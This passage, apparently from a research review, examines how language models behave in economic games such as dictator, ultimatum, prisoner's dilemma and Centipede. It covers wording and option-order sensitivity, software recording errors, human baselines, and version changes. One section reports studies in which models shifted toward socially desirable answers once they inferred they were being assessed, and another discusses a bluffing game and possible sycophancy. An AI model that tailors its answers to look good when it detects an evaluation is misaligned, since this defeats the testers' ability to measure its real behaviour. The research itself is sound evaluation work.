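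The remaining roles give mixed support for b = 0.5. Both ultimatum roles are best described by b = 1. An investor who cared only about the combined payoff would send all $100, because each dollar sent raises it by $2. GPT-4 sent about $46 on average, based on the combined payoffs that Mei and colleagues report. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fits b = 0.5, but this was the first of five rounds, and a selfish player who hoped for cooperation later might also have cooperated.

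Mei and colleagues also fitted a logit, but they measured utility in dollars and left out the choice precision λ, so b alone has to account for both the preference and the noise. In the dictator game, the estimate of b then depends only on the average gift. The estimates were close, at 0.500 for GPT-4, 0.509 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.517 for people, even though the average gifts were $50, $35 and $26. At b = 0.500, the fitted model predicts that GPT-4 will pick every amount from $0 to $100 with equal probability, but GPT-4 picked $50 every time.

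Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is indifferent to how a fixed total is divided, and they try a curved one as well:

U = [b × √(own payoff) + (1 − b) × √(partner's payoff)]²

With b = 0.5, an even split of $100 is now worth 50 and keeping everything is worth 25, so the even split is the single best choice. With b = 0.6, the best gift is about $31. The curved function can therefore describe both models, but the square root was assumed, not estimated. Any function in this family that favours balance, however slightly, also makes $50 the best gift when the weights are equal.

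### Newer models and other directions

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave* (2024), Xie and colleagues extended the comparison to five families of models. The most successful model won 46.4% of the Turing comparisons, and a weight of 0.5 again fitted best, though preferences were inconsistent from game to game. They also compared whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average change needed to turn one set of answers into the other (as in the fourth column of the example). No model came close to the human spread. A model can still score well on the Turing calculation by repeating one popular answer.

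*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also reruns the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games, using four models. It collects 100 valid answers for each role and varies the persona and the form of the answer, so it can show whether a resemblance to people depends on either.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference tasks. Their tasks covered much more than social preferences, and recent results from the games do not show models steadily becoming more human-like. Some of the 2025 models that Polachek and colleagues tested gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma. The 2023 finding that chatbots are kinder than people was accurate for two models but does not generalize well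 to models now.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates 15 comparisons and argues that they share a pattern, in which models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people. Teo proposes that models retrieve the textbook solution, while people deviate from it because their powers of calculation are limited. This cannot account for the dictator game, where the textbook solution for a selfish player is to give nothing, but the models in the table gave more than people did. Teo worked largely from abstracts and could rarely extract the size of a difference, so the table is useful mainly as a guide to the literature.

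### What a model does and what it expects people to do

GPT-4 chose even splits itself, but its forecasts of human choices show that it had some idea how much people vary. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, asked four chatbots to forecast human choices instead of making their own. The benchmark consists of 106 sets of instructions from dictator experiments in 12 countries, and the participants' choices. In each prompt, the chatbot had to imagine 1,000 people in the country concerned and estimate how many would make each choice.

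GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly predicted three groups: people who keep everything, people who split evenly and people who give everything away. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing did not. But both GPT models underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism.

The 2024 draft, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gives detailed figures for GPT-4 based on 108 sets of instructions, two more than the final count. In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. The full distribution was available for 41 studies.

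| Choice | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 predicted too few even splits. This suggests that it was not projecting its own behaviour onto people, which should have led it to predict too many. Its largest error was to overestimate the number of people who would give everything away by a factor of 2.5. The summary of the final version no longer mentions the underestimate of even splits, so that finding is less certain than the finding that GPT-4 was generally too optimistic about people.

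GPT-4's forecasts changed with the rules. When dictators could take money as well as give it, GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give. But it predicted an average gift of 17.6%, whereas people took an average of 16.7%. Six games offered only two options, all or nothing, and their instructions differed by a single verb. When the instructions described "boosting" the recipient, 5% of people chose the generous option, compared with 29% when the instructions described the selfish option as "stealing". GPT-4 predicted 36.8% and 55%.

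Memorised results do not seem to explain the forecasts. A model that had memorised published results should have done better on older and better-known experiments, but Capraro and colleagues found the same bias when they kept only papers that were online before 2021, and accuracy was unrelated to how often a paper had been cited. They suggest that the bias could come from optimistic training text or from human ratings that favour agreeable answers, but they could not test either explanation.

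A model can also advise people, which is a separate task from making its own choices or forecasting other people's. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's recommendations depended on reciprocity but not on strategic risk. A tester who has measured how much a model gives cannot assume that it will recommend the same amount or predict that other people will give it.

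### A close replication and a warning

Two studies appear to disagree about whether models can stand in for human players. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a close match between the two. The study used 121 games in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S points and the defector gets T points. Across the games, S ranges from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15. With S = 0 and T = 15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With S = 10 and T = 5, cooperating pays more whatever the other player does.

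Three small open-weight models played each game 20 times. Across the games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with human rates, compared with 0.78 for the standard game-theoretic prediction. The correlation was 0.70 for Mistral 7B, which cooperated far more often than people did. It was 0.79 for Qwen2.5 7B, but that model's choices were much closer to the game-theoretic prediction than to human behavior.

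*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a single game. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the request indicates how many steps ahead a player reasons. The typical choice among 108 people was 17.

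Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, two Llama 3 models and two Llama 2 models. Most models chose 19 or 20. Every model's distribution of choices differed significantly from the human one, and larger models were not reliably closer to it. When a rule change made 20 more attractive, people chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12.

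Attempts to make the models' answers match people's mostly failed. Step-by-step reasoning and demographic personas did not produce human-like distributions, and when the prompt included examples, the models largely copied them. Only GPT-4o fine-tuned on the original participants' answers and reasons gave a distribution that Gao and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from the human one. Because it was trained on those same answers, this result does not show that it would match people in another game.

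The choice of model explains little of the disagreement, because Gao and colleagues' eight models included Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model that did well in the other study. The two studies measured different things. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared average cooperation rates across many games, which tests whether a model responds to payoffs as a group of people does. A correlation can also be high when a model cooperates less than people overall. Llama's was 0.89, although it cooperated 40% of the time against 48% for people. Gao and colleagues compared the whole distribution of answers in one game, and with 1,000 answers per model, even small differences become statistically significant.

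A matching average rate also doesn't show how individuals behave. If half of all choices in a game are cooperative, half the people may always cooperate, or each person may be undecided. The human data contained several types of player, including 17% who always cooperated and 30% who seemed to care about coming out ahead of the other player. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to reproduce only the totals. Researchers who need this variety among players have to add it, for instance by giving simulated players different SVO profiles.

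The amount of tuning also differed. When Llama had to answer with a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random. It matched people's cooperation after Cera Palatsi and colleagues rewrote the instructions, led the model through the payoffs in steps and used Qwen to reject answers with faulty logic. They kept the versions of the step-by-step prompt and the logic check that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. People also cooperate most in those games, which make up 21 of the 121, so part of the match came from this selection. Gao and colleagues warn that adjusting prompts and models until the desired result appears resembles p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is statistically significant.

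The replication still has some value, because removing arithmetic errors is reasonable and the tuning did not make Mistral or Qwen match people. The fairest test would use games that were not used in the tuning. Cera Palatsi and colleagues simulated 320 further combinations of S and T and registered their predictions in advance, but people had not yet played those games. Until they do, the result supports only the claim that, after careful preparation, one of three models reproduced the average responses of one group of people to changing payoffs.

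A model's familiarity with a game may also affect how closely its play resembles people's. Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the instructions of the shekel game and of the beauty contest, a much better-known test of the same kind of reasoning. The models recited the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75–100% of the time, but almost never did so for the shekel game. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The fact that a model plays a famous game as people do is therefore weak evidence that it will do the same in an unfamiliar one.

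### Which people, and whether to match them

The human baseline in these comparisons depends on whose data the researchers happened to have. Mei and colleagues compared models with students. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared them with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played for lottery tickets. In the experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied, Indian villagers' offers in the ultimatum game halved as the stakes rose.

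The choice of human baseline can reverse a conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away 22% in the dictator game, slightly more than the 20% Fehr and Charness consider typical, but less than the 26% of Mei and colleagues' students, the 28% in Engel's meta-study and the 31% in the Capraro benchmark. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varies even more. The students cooperated in 45.1% of first rounds, whereas people who kept changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time in the data that Gao and Raffo used. A model that cooperated 35% of the time would be more cooperative than the people who changed partners but less cooperative than the students. The best baseline is a group that resembles the people the model is meant to represent and that played the same game under the same rules for similar stakes.

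The human average may be the wrong target for a model that acts on someone's behalf. Mei and colleagues regard the chatbots' departures from it as mostly welcome and suggest roles for them in negotiation, dispute resolution and care. But their payoff calculations show that the chatbots' apparent fairness would sometimes leave the user with less money. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 would earn $205 on average against a human partner, who would earn $531. A person in GPT-4's place would earn $345. As an ultimatum proposer, however, GPT-4 would earn $46 and a person $34, because people's lower offers were rejected more often.

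An agent acting for a client needs accurate forecasts of how people will behave. If it were as optimistic as GPT-4, it would expect people to be more generous than they are. Its own choices should depend on what the client wants, which cannot be determined from data on students or festival-goers.

Most clients also wouldn't want a model to reproduce the spread of human choices. Mei and colleagues worry that a model used by huge numbers of people will make the same narrow range of choices everywhere, and that diversity of strategies will be lost. Copying human variety would restore some of that diversity, but it would mean treating clients arbitrarily. If a model reproduced the 60:40 pattern from the example, two clients with identical instructions could find that it had kept all $100 for one of them and given away $50 of the other's money.

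## Tests of wording, option order, system prompts and recognition of the experiment

A tester who finds that a model gives away half of $10 has learned how it answers one wording of one question. Some changes, such as listing the options in reverse, swapping the labels A and B, or paraphrasing the instructions, leave the available payoffs the same. No preference over payoffs can explain a different answer after such a change, so these changes test reliability directly.

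Even a perfectly consistent chooser might respond to other changes. Someone may give away half of $10 but not half of $10,000, or share more with a friend than with a stranger. If a model's answer changes with the stake, the currency or the recipient, the model may be unreliable, or it may have a coherent preference that depends on these things. Some changes to the system prompt, such as deleting "You are a helpful assistant", give the model no new information about the decision, but a page of instructions about its character might reasonably change what it does.

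### How often form alone changes the answer

In the August 2026 experiments with twelve small open-weight models, Bin Tareaf separated changes that only rearranged information the models already had from changes to the content. Rearrangements, such as listing the actions in the opposite order or setting out a persona as a table, produced a statistically significant shift in 8 of 71 comparisons. Content changes, such as a self-interested persona or a moralised description of the actions, did so in 56 of 111.

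Most of the purely formal changes had little effect, but some had very large effects. Qwen3 14B cooperated in 85% of rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in about 27% when the two actions appeared in the opposite order. The same swap reduced Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation by 40 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B contributed 21 points more of its endowment to a public good when its persona was described in a table instead of a sentence.

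The count of 8 in 71 probably understates the problem, because Bin Tareaf classes a request for step-by-step reasoning as a change of content, although it leaves the payoffs and available actions unchanged. That request lowered Qwen3 8B's cooperation by 99 points. Even if it changes only how the model decides, a tester who wants to report "the model's preference" still has to choose between two opposite results.

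The usual remedy for order bias is to present the options in both orders and average the results. For Qwen3 14B, the average cooperation rate would be about 56%, which the model shows in neither order. Averaging removes the bias from a comparison between models, but a user who asks the question once will still get an answer that depends on the order. Closed models can have the same weakness, since those that Buchanan and Foster tested nearly always picked the same label even when both options were identical.

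### Ten wordings of one split

Einwiller and colleagues (November 2025) ran the most direct test of paraphrased instructions in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions by hand and gave each one to eight models ten times at a temperature of 1, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. The models were DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version), Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

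They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight settings for each. The system prompt was empty, very short, or long and similar to those used in the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. The amounts included numbers with ten and twenty decimal places. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. The defaults were the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", an amount of 10, and dollars.

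DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini's split changed sharply with small differences in the instructions. It also gave away a larger proportion as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller proportion, and it was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". An unusual preference over payoffs could explain the effect of the amount, but not the effect of the unit's name, because both names refer to the same currency.

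Short system prompts made little difference to most models. The long DeepSeek prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous, and the Grok prompt had the same effect on Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. The Claude prompt had no significant effect. Commercial products usually have long system prompts, so tests of the bare model may not predict how a product will behave.

Some of the paper's conclusions are hard to reconcile. It lists DeepSeek both among the models that the long prompt made more generous and among those that hardly deviated from an even split in any setting. The paper also plots pooled answers, which mixes the variation between wordings with the variation between repetitions of one wording. In such a plot, a model that is sensitive to wording, giving $3 under five wordings and $7 under the other five, would look much like one that is not and varies between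 $3 and $7 under all ten.

Each model also first replied freely and was then given its own reply to convert into two numbers, the amount kept and the amount given. If a model confused the two amounts in the second step, a stable choice would look erratic. Using the same program or the same judge to convert all eight models' replies, and checking a sample by hand, would have shown how much of the instability came from the choices themselves.

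### When the software makes the choice

Recording errors can be large enough to create a finding. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined 1,855 games they had already reported. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no move, so the software filled one in. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software entered defection for 1,498 of the model's 1,920 recorded choices.

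In the uncorrected data for all seven models, cooperation fell to 76% as the game went on, but among valid answers it stayed between 89% and 95%. A reader who saw only the uncorrected data would have concluded that cooperation was breaking down, as it often does among people.

Bin Tareaf found a related flaw in an experiment on how groups of models settle on a shared name. The software showed every agent the ten names in the same order and replaced unreadable replies with the first name on the list. Several models agreed almost immediately, apparently without negotiating. When each agent saw the names in its own random order and unreadable replies were replaced with random names, five of these models still agreed, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. The minimum for detecting agreement was 50.

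A tester can guard against such errors by reporting how many answers were invalid and how they were handled. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (July 2025) found that only four of the twelve published experiments it reviewed gave the proportion of invalid answers. Dropping invalid answers is safer than replacing them, but it can also bias the result if a model refuses or runs out of space more often in one condition than in another.

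### The SVO slider in four versions

In October 2026, Saponara and colleagues applied these checks to social value orientation, an angle that summarises how much weight a chooser gives to another's payoff. They tested four open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters) and four closed models from OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, and the smaller Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. All eight answered without written reasoning. The researchers used first-token probabilities instead of collecting repeated answers. These were available for only the five most probable tokens, but each slider item has nine options, so the calculation could miss some less likely choices.

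Each model took the test with the nine options in their standard order and in reverse, and under two system prompts. One prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice it most preferred. The other told it that it was an expert and should predict what a participant would prefer.

Reversing the order of the options lowered the average score across models even though the payoffs were the same, which makes the measure unreliable in the strict sense. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower in the reversed order and GPT-5.4 scored higher, so no single correction would fix all three.

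Unlike the other changes, switching from choosing to predicting changes the question itself. Scores were higher on average when the models predicted. Most models' scores changed only a little, but GPT-5.4's went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in the standard order. A selfish person who thinks well of others would show the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't prove that GPT-5.4's answers are unstable. But it does mean testers can't use the two prompts interchangeably.

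All the average scores stayed between about 8 and 37 degrees, the range set by the most common human scores. The boundary between "individualistic" and "prosocial" is at 22.45 degrees, near the middle of this range. A moderate shift can therefore change a model's label, which is a reason to report the angle and how much it changes between versions of the test.

### Imposing a preference that the model may not have

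Saponara and colleagues also had the models play the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing to take or pass. The pot starts at 40 points, and each pass adds 40. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. If nobody takes in six turns, both players get nothing in one version and 140 points each in the other. In either version, a purely selfish player who reasons backwards from the end would take on the first turn.

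Play varied a lot between models but little between the two versions of the game or the two system prompts. It also stayed similar when the researchers swapped the action labels and the player labels. So the models' behaviour in this game was more stable than their scores on the slider. On average, the slider score had no detectable relationship with how a model played. With eight models, however, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

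The researchers then imposed preferences on the models. They put each of 56 sets of people's slider choices into the system prompt, along with the resulting angle and its label, and told the model to act accordingly. Weighting the results by how common each profile was among those people brought play closer to the human pattern. The average error fell by 36% in the version with a fair ending and by 25% in the other.

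The models used the imposed angle sensibly. In the version with a fair ending, the fitted probability of taking on the third turn was about 78% for a profile of 0 degrees and 35% for one of 37 degrees. On the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, more prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely, which is also sensible because passing would leave both players with zero.

The models' choices still often fit people's poorly. In the version that ends with nothing, a player who took or passed at random was closer to the human pattern than six of the eight models. Because the prompt gave the model a label and an instruction to follow it, good results show that the model can work out what a prosocial or selfish person would do, but are not evidence that it already had such a preference. Saponara and colleagues draw the same distinction, and conclude that imposed profiles can be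 useful for simulating people even if the model has no stable preferences of its own.

### Scores that expire with a version

GPT-5.1 was the only model in this experiment that cooperated by default. In the version with a fair ending, it passed on every turn. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third turn onwards. Two copies of GPT-5.1 would reach the end and receive 140 points each, while two copies of GPT-5.4 would stop by the third turn, when the player who takes gets 90 points and the other gets 30.

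Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the later model for sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user. They did not test this, and other changes in training could have had the same effect. A company that had chosen GPT-5.1 because it cooperated would care less about the cause than about an apparently minor update reversing the result.

Open-weight models show similar reversals between versions. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5 7B cooperated in 7% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and Qwen2.5 7B in all of them. Anyone can still download the older version, but outside researchers cannot repeat a test on a closed model once its owner withdraws it. According to Pechon-Elkins and Chun, Google scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash to shut down in March 2026, so other researchers can no longer investigate why that model treated "BTC" and "Bitcoin" differently.

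A published score should therefore include the exact model identifier and the dates of the test. Anyone who relies on the score needs to rerun the test after every update, preferably with the original prompts, since new wording could also change the score.

### The same game in different stories

Retelling a game as a story is a stronger change than a paraphrase. Dong and colleagues wrote 40 stories for each of their seven tasks, keeping the payoffs and available actions the same. They use a distance between 0 and 1 to measure how badly a regression fitted to some stories carries over to a new story. A distance of 0 means that the regression produces the same pattern of predictions and choices as one fitted to the new story.

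The average distance for four models was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.2 for the beauty contest and for games shown as payoff tables. It was much larger in the tasks that researchers use to measure social preferences: 0.46 for public goods, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for both the dictator and trust games.

These distances do not measure the change in dollars, and a slight shift in the predictions can produce a large distance. Another of their measures suggests a more modest effect. Adding the story as a variable to a regression of choices on payoffs explained, on average, a further 7.6 percentage points of the variation, or 3.4 points when the models reasoned step by step. These averages cover all seven tasks, so they could hide larger effects in the social ones.

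Step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance by about 80% in the payoff-table games but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game. The reasoning may have focused models on the payoffs when these were explicit, and on ideas about fairness suggested by the story when they were not. Dong and colleagues collected DeepSeek-R1's answers only for lotteries, the beauty contest and payoff tables, so its good results are not evidence that reasoning models handle the dictator game consistently.

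Dong and colleagues argue that a model aligned with its user should ignore the story, because only the payoffs matter. This holds if the user cares about nothing else. They give whether the proposer is called "Player A" or "Employee 47" as an example of an irrelevant detail, but a user who shares more readily with colleagues might think the second name matters.

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) examines a contrast in which the relationship between the players clearly changes. It uses cooperation rates read from the charts of an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, with no new tests. Lorè and Heydari had presented four games either as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. Each model played each game 300 times in each setting, at a temperature of 0.8. The rates below are approximate, and all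 three models are long out of date.

| Game | GPT-3.5: business / friends | GPT-4: business / friends | LLaMa 2: business / friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% / 32% | 0% / 99% | 3% / 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% / 34% | 0% / 99% | 14% / 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% / 34% | 82% / 100% | 57% / 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% / 43% | 100% / 100% | 86% / 100% |

In the snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating only if the other player defects. In the stag hunt, cooperating is better only if the other player also cooperates, and in prisoner's delight it is always better. GPT-4's choices followed these differences fairly closely in the business story, but in the friends story it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. A tester would therefore call it self-interested after using only the business story, but unconditionally cooperative after using only the friends story.

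GPT-3.5's choices changed least between the stories, but that doesn't mean it played well. In the business version of prisoner's delight, it defected 81% of the time, although cooperating would always have earned it more. A model that ignored the game would pass every rewording test, so a tester also needs to check that the answers change when the payoffs do.

Rewording can also change how two models compare. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested a game in which players with a low number could bluff by claiming a higher one. They described the game as a story, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58–59% of the time under all three descriptions. GPT-4o mini bluffed far less than Haiku in the story version (8%), but more in the formal (67%) and bare (65%) versions.

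The story version was also the only one that used the word "bluff" and the only one that did not repeat the range of permitted claims in each round. These differences could also have contributed. The first release of the same paper reported no bluffing in the reworded versions, because an error in the analysis turned missing data into zeros. Although the experiment concerns deception rather than generosity, it shows that a framing effect can be present in one model and absent in another.

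### One conversation or many

The number of questions in a prompt can also affect the answers. In a single-turn design, the tester puts all the questions into one message. In a multi-turn design, the tester asks them one at a time in one conversation, so the model's input includes its earlier answers.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compared the two designs using 25 budgets in which the cost of giving varied. It tested GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek V3 (March 2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the consistency of their choices by GARP score, where 1 means no contradictions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored at least 0.99 in both designs. When all the questions came in one message, Llama's score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889. Average human scores in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967, so the design alone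 moved Llama from just above the human range to well below it.

Offering a list of 21 amounts instead of letting the model name any amount also significantly changed 11 of 20 results in the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games. The authors recommend multi-turn conversations for tasks with several questions, and open answers wherever the task allows.

That advice suits comparisons with people, who also answer one question after another and remember what they said. It is less suitable for testing whether a model has a stable preference. A model whose first answer states a rule can score perfectly by repeating it, and might follow a different rule in the next conversation. Asking every question in a fresh conversation prevents this. It is best to use both methods, because consistency within a conversation and between conversations are separate properties, and a user may need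 either.

### Recognising the experiment

Rewording also matters because language models have read about these games in public text, which includes the instructions, the usual results and much discussion of what they mean. Gao and colleagues found that models could usually recite the instructions of the beauty contest when asked. Huang, Li and colleagues warned in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) that fixed, classical versions of the games are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data. They built eight games with adjustable numbers to reduce this risk. GPT-3.5 was robust to changes such as new prompt templates but generalised poorly to new settings of the games. Either memorised answers or weak reasoning about unfamiliar numbers would produce this pattern.

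Asking a model whether it recognises a game may reveal little about how it will behave. Bin Tareaf asked this outside the games and found that recognition did not predict behaviour in any of them. A model may identify a game without using what it learned about it in training, or reproduce a familiar result without being able to identify the source.

Changing the payoffs is more informative, provided that a model repeating remembered results would choose differently from one responding to the new payoffs. Bin Tareaf used three kinds of variant. The first kept the payoffs and changed the story, the second also changed the numbers, and the third made the famous result unprofitable. In the ultimatum game, the third paid 40 points for a rejection. People often reject offers below about 30, so a model that copied them and a model that maximized points would both reject 20 and both accept 50. They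 would differ only on offers between 30 and 40. When the models made the offers, seven out of nine never produced one in that range, so Bin Tareaf had to supply a fixed list of offers.

Qwen3 32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game. In the new version it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those two would have earned it more. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised human boundary. A preference for equality could explain the new threshold too. Suppose the model doesn't mind being behind (α = 0), which would fit accepting everything in the ordinary game, and suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. With the Fehr-Schmidt function, rejecting is then worth 40 − 40β, and the model accepts an offer of s if

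s ≥ 40(1 − β)

Any β between about 0.18 and 0.25 produces the threshold seen in Qwen3 32B. A tester could separate the two explanations by raising the payment for rejection to 60. A memorised threshold would stay near 30, while one produced by this preference would move to between 45 and 50.

A tester can also disguise the game, but a disguise can add customs, relationships and ownership that the original lacked, as happened when Cook and colleagues turned a dictator game into a currency trade. If the answer changes, the tester can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the experiment or responded to the new situation. Using several disguises with different social meanings would help. If generosity fell by a similar amount in all of them, recognition of the original experiment would be a more plausible cause than any one custom.

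New payoffs and disguises can also make the task harder to understand, so experiments that use them need comprehension checks. Ross and colleagues fitted preferences only for models that passed a test of basic competence, such as calculating what each player would receive from an offer. Six of their nine models passed for the ultimatum game, and only two for a set of gambles. In the Centipede experiment, five models answered all six comprehension questions correctly more than 97% of the time, while GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B did so less than 23% of the time. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini, with imposed human profiles, came closest to human play in the version with a fair ending. Without the comprehension test, a reader might have taken that match as evidence that the model understood the game.

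Passing a comprehension test is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that can work out the payoffs when asked may still not use them when it chooses. Testers should also put the questions in a separate conversation, or run the game with and without them, because the questions could draw the model's attention to the payoffs.

### Giving the answer that looks good

A model might also choose what it expects an examiner to approve of. Most of the evidence for this comes from personality questionnaires. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes an experiment by Salecha and colleagues with GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2. Once the models had seen enough questions to infer that someone was assessing them, their answers shifted towards the socially desirable ends of the scales.

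Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a way to reduce bias towards socially desirable answers in nine models. They gave the models made-up personas with known traits, so they could compare the answers with the intended profile. Ordinary rating scales produced a large and consistent bias. Making the models choose between pairs of equally desirable statements about different traits greatly reduced it, and the answers still largely matched the intended profiles.

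An economic game could use the same idea. In the standard dictator game, giving half looks better than giving nothing, so a wish to look good and a dislike of inequality lead to the same choice. If the model instead chooses between $10 for each player and $9 for itself and $15 for the other player, neither option obviously looks better, because one is equal and the other is generous. A tester would first have to check that people, or other models, rate the two options as about equally admirable.

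Researchers often don't hide from the model that it is being tested. Saponara and colleagues' prompt for the slider began by telling the model that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment. GPT-5.4 still gave self-interested answers in the standard order, and Gemma 3 offered nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator games, so an urge to look kind can't explain those results.

However, which answer looks good may depend on who seems to be asking. To an economist, the correct answer might be the one that earns the most. In one of Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games, DeepSeek-R1 could not determine which kind of answer the user wanted. If models resolve this uncertainty differently, recognizing the test could make one appear generous and another selfish.

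A direct test would keep the payoffs the same and change only the model's evidence that it is in an experiment. In one condition, the model would be told that it is taking part in a study. In a second, it would fill in a form to divide a realistic budget between two departments, as part of a longer job. The second condition also changes the social setting, so the test needs a third, in which the model does the same office task but is told that researchers will score its choice. A difference between the second and third conditions would be evidence that awareness of being in an experiment affects the model's choices.

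### People are sensitive to wording too

Defenders of these experiments can reply that human choices also depend on how a game is described. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. If nobody concludes from this that people lack social preferences, it seems unfair to conclude from similar changes that models lack them.

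The reply is strongest when the aim is to simulate people and the description contains social information. Players can infer from a name that suggests a community what others are likely to do and approve of, so a model that ignored the name would be a worse simulation. But the model also has to respond in the same direction as people and by a similar amount. GPT-4's forecasts of people's choices in Capraro and colleagues' "boosting" and "stealing" games were roughly right about the size of the effect but badly wrong about the level. GPT-4's own cooperation rose from zero between executives to 99% between friends, which is the expected direction but leaves almost no room for the large individual differences found among people.

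The reply is much weaker for changes that carry no information, such as the order of options. People are also sensitive to order, and experimenters deal with this by randomising it. But people's habits differ, and some of them cancel out in a group. Every copy of a model has the same bias, so thousands of users who receive the same prompt can all get the answer that happened to be listed first.

Pointing out that people are also swayed by wording doesn't help someone who wants to delegate decisions either. If a client asks for an even division and the word "BTC" leads the model to choose an uneven one, the client is no better off because a person might have done the same.

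If people's choices also depend on the description, a single β or SVO angle is an incomplete summary of people too, and comparing models with people does not justify reporting a single number for a model. It would be better to estimate how the preference varies with the kind of situation. A tester could write twenty stories about friends and twenty about business, fit a separate β to half of each set, and predict the choices in the other half. If the predictions were accurate, the model's preference would depend on the relationship in a regular way. If they failed even among stories about friends, the relationship could not explain the variation, and the estimates would describe little more than the stories used to fit them.

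## Tests of whether measured preferences predict other behaviour

A tester can fit a β or an SVO angle to almost any set of answers, however erratic. The number describes a preference only if it also predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Psychologists call this **predictive validity**. It is one kind of evidence for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

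Suppose a model's choices put its β between 0.5 and 0.6. A new menu offers it either $12 for itself and $2 for another player, or $7 each. The uneven option is worth 12 − 10β to the model, which is less than 7, so it should choose the even one. This is an easy test, because the new menu closely resembles the old ones. It would be harder to use the same β to predict what the model contributes to a public good, or how it divides a user's budget. All of these predictions also need a benchmark, because if nearly every model takes the even split, a tester could predict that choice without measuring β.

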